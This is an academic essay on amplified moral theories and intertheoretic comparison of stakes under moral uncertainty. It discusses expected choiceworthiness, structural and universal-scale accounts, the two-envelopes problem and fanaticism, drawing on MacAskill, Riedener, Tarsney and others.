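# Amplified Moral Theories and the Comparison of Stakes under Moral Uncertainty

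## What an amplified moral theory is and how it changes a decision

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about moral principles rather than about facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a woman who could spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She can know all of this and still not know whether she must give the money away, because she may be unsure how much she owes to strangers on the other side of the world.

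If a moral theory makes some options better than others by definite amounts, an amplified version of it ranks all the options in the same order and keeps the same proportions between the gaps, but makes every gap larger, so more is at stake in every choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a different theory or the same one stated in bigger numbers. The disagreement has practical consequences because, on a leading account of how to act under moral uncertainty, a theory's influence grows with its stakes.

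### Weighing theories by credence and stakes

Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists wanted people to avoid any act with even a slight chance of being wrong, while Jesuits permitted an act if the principle in its favour was at least as probable as the principle against it. The subject then received little attention until the late twentieth century, and sustained work on it began with Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

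Some philosophers, called externalists, think moral uncertainty poses no problem, because what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. Others think she should act on the theory she finds most probable. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, object to this second view with an example. Someone has 51% credence (degree of belief) in a theory on which option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is fine. If she follows the more probable theory, she chooses A and runs a 49% risk of a grave wrong in order to avoid a slight one, which looks reckless.

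Their own answer needs a quantity. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory. The reasons can come from good consequences, but they can equally come from rights or promises, so the word does not favour any one kind of theory. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, or MEC for short, is to multiply an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, the doctoral thesis behind much of the later book, gives the formula, which written out in full is:

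EC(A) = C(T1)·CW1(A) + C(T2)·CW2(A) + … + C(Tn)·CWn(A)

Here C(Ti) is the credence in theory Ti, and CWi(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory.

This is the standard rule for choosing when the facts are uncertain, with moral theories in place of possible states of the world. MacAskill and Ord argue that the rule should also apply to moral uncertainty. They imagine someone who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons, and who can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. If factual and moral doubt called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

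MacAskill and Ord also illustrate the rule with a case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and giving each half would bring both to 49. Susan is certain that welfare simply adds up, but she is evenly divided over whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or counts as much as a human's.

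| Option | Charlotte counts for nothing | Charlotte counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is not the best option on either theory, so Susan can be certain that it is at least slightly wrong. It still comes out ahead by a wide margin when she weighs the two theories together.

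The sum works because the two theories clearly share a unit, since they agree about what Anne's welfare is worth. Many pairs of theories have no such obvious common unit. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show what MEC requires, killing one person would save five, and someone is divided between classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To apply MEC, this person has to compare the badness of four extra deaths on the first theory with the badness of a forbidden killing on the second. This requires an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that a difference in choiceworthiness on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference on another. MEC can't be applied without such comparisons, so MacAskill and Ord restrict it to cases where they are available.

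### The arbitrary unit

Comparing stakes across theories is hard even when each theory already assigns numbers to its options, because of how those numbers are derived. The usual approach, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice, derives them from the way a theory ranks gambles. Suppose that, on some theory, A is better than B and B is better than C. If a guarantee of B is exactly as choiceworthy as an even chance of A or C, then B sits halfway between them. If matching B takes a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, then B sits nine tenths of the way up from C. Enough judgements of this kind settle the proportions between all the gaps, but not how big any gap is.

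Temperature works in much the same way. Converting degrees Celsius to degrees Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so readings of 10, 20 and 40 °C become 50, 68 and 104 °F. The second gap is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18), so that ratio is a real feature of the temperatures. But 40 is twice 20 only because of where Celsius puts its zero, since 104 is not twice 68. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is a positive affine transformation. It can change a theory's unit and zero point, which are conventions, but it preserves the theory's interval-scale structure, which consists of the ranking of the options and the ratios of the differences between them.

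For MEC the arbitrary zero is harmless. The comparison between two options depends only on differences:

EC(A) − EC(B) = the sum, over all theories, of C(Ti) × [CWi(A) − CWi(B)]

Adding 1,000 to every number on one theory makes no difference, because the extra cancels inside the bracket. Multiplying every number on that theory by 1,000 makes its bracket 1,000 times as large and leaves the others unchanged. The choice of unit doesn't affect how a single theory ranks the options, but it can change which option comes out best when several theories are weighed together.

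Sceptics about intertheoretic comparison use this in what MacAskill and colleagues call the arbitrary unit argument. If a theory's choiceworthiness is nothing more than its ranking of options and gambles, it contains no unit, so it would be meaningless to call a unit on one theory larger than a unit on another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares the difficulty to trying to average 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

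The analogy with Celsius and Fahrenheit fails here because rival moral theories have no pair of fixed points that everybody accepts. The two temperature scales measure the same thing, and anyone can align them by putting both thermometers first in melting ice and then in boiling water. Some philosophers look for local fixed points between moral theories. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes comparisons within classes of theories that share principles, much as Susan's two theories share Anne's welfare.

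### The definition

MacAskill and colleagues define an amplified theory in two steps. Two theories Ti and Tj have the same interval-scale structure if there is some number k above 0 and some constant c such that, for every option A,

CWi(A) = k·CWj(A) + c

Ti is then an amplified version of Tj if the two have the same structure and the difference in choiceworthiness between any two options is greater on Ti than on Tj. The constant cancels when we subtract one option's number from another's, so each difference on Ti is k times the matching difference on Tj, and "greater" means that k is more than 1. MacAskill's earlier thesis states the condition directly in terms of k. A theory on which all options are equally choiceworthy has no amplified version, because k times zero is zero.

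The book illustrates the idea with five options, A to E, marked at different heights on two vertical lines, one for each theory. On both lines the gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B, but on the second line every gap is twice as long as the matching gap on the first. Drawn side by side, the two theories look obviously different.

But the drawing assumes that the two theories' values are already on one scale. The equation in the definition isn't enough to show this, because it also describes a change of units. Suppose one town's recorded temperatures run from 10 to 20 over a day, and another's run from 50 to 68. The second set of numbers is the first multiplied by 1.8, with 32 added. If both records are in Celsius, the second town had the bigger swing in temperature. If only the second is in Fahrenheit, the two towns had the same temperatures. We can't tell which is true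 from the numbers alone, without knowing whether they are on the same scale.

The same holds for k. A value of 2 means "twice as much at stake" only if both theories already lie on a common scale of choiceworthiness. If each theory has only its own unit, k reflects a choice of notation. The definition describes what an amplified theory would be, but it cannot establish that any exist, because whether there is a common scale is disputed. MacAskill and colleagues believe there is one and argue from examples that amplified pairs are possible, so on their view every value of k yields a distinct theory.

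### One choice, three sets of beliefs

The following example has two options, A and B, and assumes for now that the theories share a common scale. On theory T, A is better than B by 4. On a rival theory R, B is better than A by 5. Doubling T gives the amplified version of T with k equal to 2, on which A is better than B by 8. For convenience, the worse option has a choiceworthiness of 0 on each theory; the choice of zero point doesn't affect how A and B compare.

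| Credences | Expected choiceworthiness of A | Expected choiceworthiness of B | Choice under MEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ in T, ½ in R | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| ½ in T doubled, ½ in R | 4 | 2.5 | A |
| ¼ in T, ¼ in T doubled, ½ in R | 3 | 2.5 | A |

In all three rows, the person has half her credence in the view that A is better and half in the view that B is. She learns nothing about A or B from one row to the next. Only her estimate of how much is at stake if A is better changes, and that is enough to reverse the decision. Moving just one eighth of her total credence from T to T doubled produces an exact tie at 2.5, and moving any more makes A the choice. With a factor far larger than 2, a far smaller credence would be enough. This raises the worry about fanaticism, which is that a tiny credence in enormous stakes could dominate a decision.

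The amplification causes this change, and splitting T into two versions has no effect by itself. If the person split her 50% credence in T evenly between two versions with the same stakes, A would get 1 from each, 2 in all, and B would still win. Splitting a theory can, however, change the result under the rule of following one's most probable theory. MacAskill and Ord describe someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, who then notices that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives 30% to each. The non-consequentialist theory is now her most probable one, so the recommendation flips. MEC avoids that problem, but its recommendations can change when the stakes do, while those of the simpler rule cannot.

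Amplifying a theory also has the same effect on choices as having more confidence in it. Someone with half her credence in T doubled and half in R will make the same choice in every possible situation as someone with two thirds in T and one third in R, so you can't tell from their choices which of them holds the amplified theory. In the present case, the second person's totals are about 2.67 for A and 1.67 for B, the same proportion as 4 to 2.5.

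Without R, a person certain of T and a person certain of T doubled never choose differently. Doubling all the numbers doesn't change which option is best, even among gambles. For example, a 30% chance of 10 beats a sure 2 (an expected value of 3 against 2), and a 30% chance of 20 beats a sure 4 (6 against 4). The factor of 2 affects what the person does only when they also have some credence in a theory with a different structure.

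By one test, T doubled is not a distinct theory from T. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, whose proposal MacAskill and Ord quote, would count two theories as versions of the same one if and only if a person is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. T and T doubled meet that condition. But Gustafsson and Torpman devised the test to defend a form of the rule that you should follow your most probable theory. Stakes play no part in that rule, so it is unsurprising that they play no part in the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related but stronger doubt. If two theories rank every possible action and outcome the same way, it is hard to see what evidence could favor one over the other, or what could justify any particular division of credence between them.

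Accepting that T doubled is a distinct theory from T does not settle how much influence it should have. A person who accepts this could give T doubled twice as much influence per unit of credence, as MEC does by default. She could instead hold that theories in which she has equal credence should have equal influence, and so normalise them, which means rescaling their numbers so that none gains influence from having larger ones. Or she could leave the numbers as they are and give T doubled hardly any credence.

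Answering no to the first question raises a problem. The verdict for B in the first row depends on T's 4 being smaller than R's 5, which is also an intertheoretic comparison. Normalising could provide such a comparison while giving T and T doubled identical numbers. But anyone who compares the 4 and the 5 directly has already put T and R on a common scale, and it is then hard to see why a theory with a gap of 8 should make less sense than one with a gap of 4.

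## Whether the amplified theory is a different theory

The equation that defines an amplified theory also describes a change of notation, so anyone who thinks such theories exist needs a further reason. In *Intertheoretic Comparisons of Choice-Worthiness*, the fifth chapter of their book, MacAskill and colleagues look for one in cases where people change their minds about morality. These people could end up with either of two views that rank everything alike but differ in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues use the cases against structural accounts, which compare theories only through formal features of the numbers they assign, such as the distance between the best option and the worst.

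### The argument against structural accounts

The argument has two premises. The first is that a person can reasonably have credence in two distinct theories, one of which is an amplified version of the other. The second is that if this is reasonable, all structural accounts are false.

The second premise follows from how structural accounts work. Suppose three options have a choiceworthiness of 0, 1 and 5 on one theory, and of 0, 2 and 10 on its amplified version. An account that sets the gap between best and worst to 1 on every theory will give the options 0, 0.2 and 1 on both. Other formal measures also give the two theories identical numbers, because they use only the ratios of differences in choiceworthiness, which are the same on both theories. On a structural account, then, anyone who thinks that twice as much is at stake on the second theory is mistaken, whatever her reasons.

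One example of a reasonable person with credence in such a pair would therefore be enough. MacAskill's 2014 thesis already makes the argument, but its first premise is that amplified theories are possible. The book's premise is only that it is reasonable to believe in them, which is easier to defend. Both versions target the idea that structure makes comparisons true, so someone who thinks two theories have no true comparison, and equalises them for the sake of fairness, can accept the argument.

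### Sophie's change of view

The main example is Sophie, who starts as a partialist utilitarian. She thinks everyone's welfare matters, but that her relationships with family and friends give their welfare extra value. Then she comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally, and she sees two ways this could be true. On what MacAskill and colleagues call Benthamite utilitarianism, relationships add nothing, so her friends matter only as much as strangers always did. On what they call kinship utilitarianism, she stands in a morally important relationship to every human being, so strangers matter as much as her friends always did.

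Suppose that on her old view a unit of welfare was worth 1 for a stranger and 5 for a friend.

| View | Stranger's welfare | Friend's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Partialist (her old view) | 1 | 5 |
| Benthamite | 1 | 1 |
| Kinship | 5 | 5 |

The Benthamite and kinship views agree about which of any two acts is better, and about the proportions between differences in value. But the kinship view looks like the Benthamite view amplified by a factor of 5.

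MacAskill and colleagues find five differences between the Benthamite view and the kinship view. On the Benthamite view, killing someone is wrong only because it reduces welfare. On the kinship view, it also violates an obligation that comes from a relationship, so the killer does two wrong things, which is worse than doing one. The Benthamite view keeps what Sophie used to think about strangers, while the kinship view keeps what she used to think about friends. Different feelings are also fitting, since Sophie might be disappointed to learn that her friends matter no more than anyone else, while the kinship view might give her a sense of wonder at her connection to people she has never met. The evidence can also favour one view over the other. She might reject the Benthamite view because she finds it abhorrent to downgrade her friends, or reject the kinship view because she finds it metaphysically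 "spooky" that relationships could add value to welfare.

The last difference concerns what Sophie should do while she is unsure. Suppose she has 20% credence in one of the two utilitarian views and 80% in a non-consequentialist theory, and that a lie would bring a stranger two units of welfare. On the non-consequentialist theory, lying is worse than not lying by 1, or 0.8 when weighted by her credence. The weighted benefit of the lie is 0.4 if her utilitarianism is Benthamite (20% of 2) and 2 if it is the kinship kind (20% of 10). Under MEC, she should lie only in the second case.

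This last difference can't prove that the two views have different stakes, because the 2 and the 10 are already on one scale. A structuralist who rescaled both theories would get the same number from each, and so the same advice. MacAskill and colleagues explain the difference in advice by the kinship view's higher stakes. They also admit that they don't yet know which of the five differences make comparisons true and which merely follow from those comparisons.

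Most of the other differences also depend on a comparison. If Sophie is disappointed about her friends, she must already think that their welfare is worth less on the Benthamite view than on her old one. A structuralist could say instead that once she stops believing in the value of relationships, the value of everyone's welfare increases to compensate. That is coherent but hard to believe, because the Benthamite route gives Sophie no reason to think anything new about strangers.

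Only the difference in grounds plainly doesn't presuppose a comparison of stakes. It shows that the theories are distinct, but not that one has larger stakes. Two wrongs are worse than one if each is as serious as the single wrong, but a theory that gives two reasons against killing could give each half the weight. So Sophie's case supports amplification only if we also accept the natural judgement that strangers are worth as much on her old view as on the Benthamite one, and friends as much on her old view as on the kinship one.

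Two further examples have the same structure. Thomas used to think human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare, because humans are rational as well as sentient. He now thinks the two are equally valuable. He may have decided that rationality adds nothing, or that animals are rational in the relevant way. Ursula used to think wrong acts were ten times as bad as wrong omissions, and now thinks they are equally bad. If omissions are worse than she thought, she might feel horror at having let people die. If acts are less bad than she thought, it might be fitting for her to blame killers less. MacAskill and colleagues say that Ursula's possible views differ in what makes acts wrong, as Sophie's do, but they don't say how.

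They also apply the idea to an old objection to utilitarianism. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel argue that because utilitarianism contains no rights, it denies people a kind of dignity that only rights can give. But there could be a version of utilitarianism on which people have rights against being killed and equally strong rights to be saved. It would have the same interval-scale structure as the version without rights, but the objection wouldn't apply to it.

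### The same reasons with larger stakes

MacAskill and colleagues present all of these as cases of amplification with different grounds. Such cases are enough to raise a problem for structural accounts, which have to ignore grounds. But they are not examples of amplification with the same grounds, where two theories agree about why every act is right or wrong and differ only in how much is at stake. Sophie has a reason to take the factor of 5 seriously, because that is what her friends were worth to her, but she has no such reason to consider a theory that differs from the Benthamite one only in making every gap 3.7 times as large.

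The sceptic's arbitrary unit argument is also harder to answer here. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a moral theory includes not only its numbers but also an account of why they are correct. This reply works for Sophie's two views, but it does not answer the argument when two theories have the same account.

In *Uncertain Values* (2021), Riedener rejects amplification of this kind. The book is about uncertainty over what is good rather than what one ought to do, but the problem is the same. Riedener imagines two versions of the view that only pleasure has value. On the Keyed Up Pleasure-Theory, you should be extremely disappointed if you caused someone a hangnail. On the Calmed Down Pleasure-Theory, you should be only mildly disenchanted if you caused masses of people to be tortured. Both versions rank all outcomes alike and with the same proportions. Jacob Ross had suggested in 2006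 that theories can differ solely in how much disappointment is warranted.

Suppose one person has the first set of attitudes and another has the second. Whenever the first person is five times as disappointed about one event as about another, so is the second. If the two versions are different theories, at least one of these people must be misjudging the value of everything. Riedener doesn't believe this and thinks one is simply more emotional than the other. We would normally criticise someone who was devastated by a hangnail because we'd expect her to care too little, in proportion, about earthquakes. If her feelings about earthquakes were proportionally stronger, she wouldn't be getting any fact wrong.

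I find no gap in this as an argument against measuring stakes by the strength of fitting feelings.

MacAskill and colleagues, however, consider using degrees of blameworthiness as the common measure of stakes and reject the idea, partly because they can't see where exact degrees would come from. If theories with the same grounds can differ in scale, the difference has to lie in choiceworthiness itself.

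### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues borrow their answer from a debate about physical quantities. Sider explains the two sides in *Comparativism versus Absolutism*, using terms from the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta. Absolutists take statements like "x has 5 kg mass" to be more fundamental than statements like "x is more massive than y", and comparativists hold the reverse.

If every object had twice its actual mass and nothing else were different, all the mass ratios would be the same, and a balance that tips left would still tip left. A comparativist has to say that this is our own world redescribed, because no mass relation between objects has changed. An absolutist can say that it is a different world, because each object's intrinsic mass is different.

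Mundy (1987), in *The Metaphysics of Quantity*, worked out a formal theory that absolutists can use. Its basic relations hold between masses, understood as properties, rather than between the objects that have them. These properties exist whether or not anything has them. Mundy argued that this avoids an unsupported assumption in earlier theories that any two objects have an actual sum. For mass, the sum would be a third object exactly as massive as the two together. In a finite universe there may be no such object, yet things would surely still have masses.

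On the universal scale account, options have amounts of choiceworthiness in the way that objects, for the absolutist, have amounts of mass. The same amounts are available whichever moral theory is true, so they can be used to compare theories. Saying that twice as much is at stake between A and B on T doubled as on T means that the difference in choiceworthiness between A and B would be twice as large if T doubled were true as it would be if T were true. The theories need not differ in any other way, so every value of k, including 3.7, gives a distinct theory, and a theory can be amplified without changing its grounds.

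But this conclusion depends on absolutism, and Sophie's case gives absolutism only limited support. MacAskill and colleagues argue that amplified theories are possible, and that absolutism explains this while comparativism seemingly can't. In all their examples, though, the two theories have different grounds and there is an earlier view to measure from. Tarsney's approach, which compares theories through the content they share, could account for these examples without a universal scale. MacAskill and colleagues object that Tarsney simply requires people to believe that a shared good has the same value on both theories, other things being equal, which is what a sceptic denies. They also have independent arguments for absolutism, including that it gives a simple reading of "this is better than it used to be" and "this is better than I thought", as comparisons between two amounts of value.

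The main argument against absolutism about mass is that absolute masses are unnecessary. *The Squared Mass-Ratios Puzzle for Comparativism* (Tricard 2025) summarises Dasgupta's version, on which "3 kg" only expresses a relation to a chosen standard, so absolute masses are undetectable, at least until we consider how things move. In Newtonian physics, a planet with twice the mass pulls twice as hard if the gravitational constant stays the same, so a world with every mass doubled might behave differently. Jacobs notes that philosophers dispute whether scaling up all masses leaves Newtonian mechanics unchanged. Choiceworthiness has no counterpart to gravity. If everything in the true moral theory mattered twice as much, the same acts would be right and acts would be ranked in the same order, so the comparativist's case is stronger for choiceworthiness than for mass.

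MacAskill and colleagues reply to a different worry, about believing in abstract properties at all. They think it has little force here, because anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be a moral realist, and it would be odd to accept moral facts while rejecting moral properties. They don't claim their account covers every view about the nature of morality. Someone with some credence in comparativism may have to treat the theories she gives credence to on that assumption as incomparable with the rest.

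### Comparisons without a universal scale

Ross proposed another way to give amplification a meaning, by working backwards from what it is appropriate to do. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory on which A is better and 90% in one on which B is better, and it is appropriate for her to choose A. Then the gap between A and B must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. T and T doubled would be different theories because they would make different choices appropriate for someone who also had credence in some third theory.

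MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. In their example, Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give much of it to the very poor. It seems appropriate for her to donate, but only because we can already see that more is at stake on Singer's view. Tarsney similarly complains that Ross's method gives us no understanding of why the comparisons hold.

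Riedener keeps the link between comparisons and choices but adds an explanation of why the comparisons hold. Suppose someone is 99% confident that all welfare counts and 1% confident that only human welfare does. She can either give a million animals long, happy lives and one person a hangnail, or spare the person and leave the animals to lives of torture. Clearly she should help the animals, so some comparisons between the two views must hold. Riedener thinks they hold because of norms about reasonable belief. Other things being equal, we should prefer simpler sets of credences, change our minds no more than new evidence requires, and have beliefs that support one another.

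Someone who has always believed that only pleasure is valuable might come to suspect that beauty is too. She should give pleasure the same value on both theories, because nothing she has learned about beauty suggests that she was wrong about pleasure. She has no reason to suppose, for example, that pleasure is worth 113.27 times as much if beauty also has value. Riedener calls this view constructivism, because norms like this one help to make the comparison true and don't merely help her discover it. Different people can reach different correct comparisons because they start from different beliefs.

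On this view, an amplified theory is a different theory only in a thin sense, because two versions of the pleasure theory differ only in how they weigh against a fixed version of some other theory. This fits MEC, under which doubling T matters only to someone who also has credence in a theory with a different structure. The view also handles Kate's case better than Ross could, because the norms explain both the comparison and the choice. But someone who thinks there is a fact about how much poverty matters, whatever anyone used to believe, will find it odd that the comparison depends on Kate's earlier opinions.

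Katzke, in *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law*, a paper for a philosophy course at Yale, goes further and argues that moral realism rules out comparisons between theories. Katzke points out that MacAskill and colleagues move too quickly from the claim that there are moral truths to moral realism, since constructivists also believe in moral truths but think they depend on our evaluative attitudes. For a realist, Katzke argues, general principles explain particular judgements, so each theory defines value in its own terms. Ordinary utilitarianism and a version that ignores Richard Nixon's welfare seem to agree about Barack Obama's welfare, but the second theory values "non-Nixonian wellbeing", which is different from wellbeing. Katzke says that a scale that existed independently of the true theory would itself be the true theory.

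That last step looks mistaken. A scale of choiceworthiness needn't tell us which acts are right, just as a scale of mass doesn't tell us how heavy anything is. Katzke's comparison with physics raises a better question, which is whether rival moral theories are about the same quantity. Newtonian mechanics and relativity define mass differently, so it isn't obvious that they assign different amounts of one quantity, and the same might be true of moral theories. Katzke thinks constructivism avoids this problem, because judgements about particular cases come first and might already refer to an absolute scale, as Thomas's seem to. Riedener, who is also a constructivist about comparisons, thinks comparisons don't need such a scale.

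### Amplifying every theory at once

If every k gives a distinct theory, it should also be possible to amplify every theory a person considers at once. Christian Tarsney put this objection to MacAskill and colleagues. Two people could have the same credences and the same views about how their theories compare, while each of the first person's theories is an amplified version of the second's. On the universal scale account, their beliefs differ. But there are infinitely many such sets of beliefs, one for each factor, and no apparent reason to choose one over the others, so whichever set a person has, its scale is almost certainly wrong.

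MacAskill and colleagues accept that such sets of beliefs are possible, and reply with a weak form of reference magnetism, the idea that what our concepts refer to depends partly on which properties exist. On their proposal, options' actual amounts of choiceworthiness determine which possible scale a person's beliefs are on. She doesn't have to pick one, and at least some of her beliefs will be roughly true. The reply is less clear for someone who divides her credence between T and T doubled. If the true theory has the same structure as both, the actual amounts could fix her scale by matching either one, and MacAskill and colleagues don't say which.

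For the purpose of making decisions, the choice of scale doesn't matter. If we multiply every difference on every theory by the same positive number k, then

new EC(A) − new EC(B) = the sum, over all theories, of C(Ti) × k × [CWi(A) − CWi(B)] = k × [EC(A) − EC(B)]

Since k is positive, whichever option was ahead stays ahead. In the earlier example, doubling T alone reversed the choice, but doubling both T and R gives A a total of 4 and B a total of 5, so B still wins. On Riedener's view, the two people in Tarsney's example then have nothing left to disagree about. A defender of the universal scale has to say that at least one of them is wrong about how much everything matters, even though they make the same choice in every situation.

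## Whether high-stakes versions dominate the decision

Amplifying every theory by the same factor changes no decision. But someone who accepts that amplified theories are distinct may have credence in many versions of each theory, and may divide that credence differently for different theories. The effect on her decisions depends on the average amplification of each theory, weighted by her credence in its versions.

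### The average multiplier

Call T and all its amplified versions the family of T, and suppose a person has credence p in the family as a whole. Let q_k be the share of p that goes to the version with k times T's stakes, so that the shares add up to 1. If A is better than B by d on T, it is better by k × d on that version. The family as a whole then adds this much to the case for A:

sum over all k of (p × q_k × k × d) = p × d × (sum over all k of q_k × k)

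The final bracket is the average of k, weighted by the shares. Under MEC, the whole family is therefore equivalent to a single theory with credence p and stakes multiplied by this average. In the earlier example, T's half of the credence was split evenly between T and T doubled, so the average was 1.5 and A's total was ½ × 1.5 × 4 = 3.

If every rival family has the same finite average, the multipliers cancel, so believing in amplified versions doesn't by itself favour any theory. Domination needs an average that is much higher for one family than for another, or one that is infinite. Here are two ways of dividing credence among versions in which k doubles each time:

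| k | Shares that quarter | Share × k | Shares that halve | Share × k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/64 | 3/16 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 3/256 | 3/32 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Total if continued forever | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | infinite |

If each version gets a quarter of the previous version's credence, versions with stakes at least 1,024 times T's have about a millionth of the family's credence and about a thousandth of its influence. If each version instead gets half the previous version's credence, all versions have equal influence and the family's average stakes are infinite. If only T's family has an infinite average, A wins however little credence the family gets and however slightly T prefers A.

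If T and R both have infinite averages, the comparison is undefined because the result depends on the order in which their versions are counted. Suppose, as before, that T prefers A by 4 and R prefers B by 5, with half the credence in each family. Each version of T adds 1 to the case for A, and each version of R adds 1.25 to the case for B. Counting one version of each at a time gives B a lead that grows without limit. Counting two versions of T for each version of R gives A a lead that grows without limit. Both methods eventually include every version. These results follow from the definitions of MEC and amplification.

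### The two-envelopes difficulty

The multipliers cancel only if we already know how T compares with R when k is 1 for both. Suppose someone thinks R's unit is equally likely to be twice T's or half of it. If she holds T's unit fixed at 1, R's unit averages ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25, so R looks weightier. If she holds R's unit fixed instead, T looks weightier by the same factor.

This resembles the two-envelope paradox, in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another and you pick one without opening it. If yours contains x, the other contains 2x or x/2, each with probability ½, so it seems to be worth 1.25x and you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, explains that one version of the argument fails because x varies between the possibilities. With $10 and $20 in the envelopes,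 x is 10 if switching doubles your money and 20 if it halves it, so you stand to gain or lose the same $10. The ratio of the other envelope's contents to yours does average 1.25, but that average is not a valid basis for choosing. As a fraction of the combined contents, each envelope averages one half, and it is safe to compare these fractions because the total is the same whichever envelope you hold.

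In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on the Reducing Suffering website, Brian Tomasik describes the moral version of the problem. You can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and you are evenly divided between counting all animals equally and weighting them by their number of neurons. The example gives an elephant a quarter as many neurons as a human, a figure Tomasik admits is wrong. Helping the elephants is then either twice or half as good as helping the human. If you fix the value of helping the human at 1, helping the elephants has an expected value of 1.25, but if you fix the value of helping the elephants at 1, helping the human has an expected value of 1.25.

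The essay argues that the solution for money doesn't apply to moral theories, because each theory's unit is arbitrary and two theories share no common unit. The problem doesn't arise for purely factual uncertainty. If you have one definite measure of pleasure, know that a human scores 1 on it, and think two elephants are equally likely to score ½ or 2, then their expected score is 1.25.

The universal scale account, on which one scale of choiceworthiness applies to all theories, does supply a common currency. On that account, the description of the person's beliefs about T and R is merely incomplete. It fits all of these sets of beliefs:

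| What stays fixed | Units if R's is twice T's | Units if R's is half T's | Average units |
|---|---|---|---|
| T's unit | T 1, R 2 | T 1, R ½ | T 1, R 1.25 |
| R's unit | T ½, R 1 | T 2, R 1 | T 1.25, R 1 |
| The total of the two | T 1, R 2 | T 2, R 1 | T 1.5, R 1.5 |

The three rows give the same ratios the same probabilities, but they involve different versions of T and R. MEC requires credences in the versions, which the ratios alone don't determine. Without a universal scale or some other basis for comparison, the rows express the same beliefs in different notation, and what MEC recommends depends on the notation we use.

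Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, thinks we sometimes have good reason to fix one unit. The project, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, estimates how much welfare different animals are capable of. It sets the human value at 1 because people know from experience how bad their own pain is, whatever the truth about neurons. Shiller suggests that if two moral theories value the same thing for exactly the same reasons, we can assume they value it equally. This works for comparing how much pleasure matters to a theory that values only pleasure and to another that also values autonomy. But T and an amplified version with the same grounds value everything for the same reasons, so Shiller's rule would give them equal stakes and remove the difference between them.

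In a comment on Shiller's post, Lukas Finnveden objects that an alien who fixed its own welfare at 1 would conclude that humans matter more, while humans conclude that the alien does. Someone who had forgotten what pleasure and pain feel like could also predictably lose money. She would be indifferent at first, so she would accept a penny to help a human rather than an alien, then pay two pennies to switch back once she had felt pain again. Shiller replies that the loss is predictable only if the alien's welfare is equally likely to be half or double hers at every level she might discover. That requires alien welfare to go as high as 2N if human welfare can go as high as N, so her beliefs would have favoured the alien from the start.

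### Credence in the larger versions

MacAskill and colleagues think we should assign credence to each version roughly as we judge moral theories in general, by consulting intuitions about cases and weighing theoretical arguments. They also think people should change their beliefs no more than new arguments require. One of their examples compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. They find it clearly implausible that an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country matters a million times as much on prioritarianism as on utilitarianism. A version of prioritarianism with stakes that large should therefore get much less credence than one that values the year about as highly as utilitarianism does.

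A high-stakes version's share of its family's credence has to be very small to keep it from greatly raising the average of k, the stakes multiplier. A version with a million times the stakes adds 1,000 to that average if its share is one in a thousand. Its share must be below one in a million for it to add less than 1.

The average k is finite only if credence falls fast enough as k grows. If k doubles from each version to the next and each version's share of credence is r times the previous one, the average is (1 − r)/(1 − 2r) for any r below ½, and infinite for r of ½ or more. It is 1.5 when r is 0.25, 3 when r is 0.4 and 25.5 when r is 0.49. If k takes every whole-number value, shares in proportion to 1/k² still give an infinite average, while shares in proportion to 1/k³ give about 1.37. In both cases, a finite average requires the total credence in versions with stakes of k or more to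 fall somewhat faster than 1/k.

Intuition is unlikely to be this precise. With r at 0.49, the version with 1,024 times the stakes gets about one part in 2,500 of its family's credence, and with r at 0.25 it gets about one part in 1.4 million. Someone could describe either share as "very little", but for the same total credence, the family with r at 0.49 has 17 times as much influence as the one with r at 0.25.

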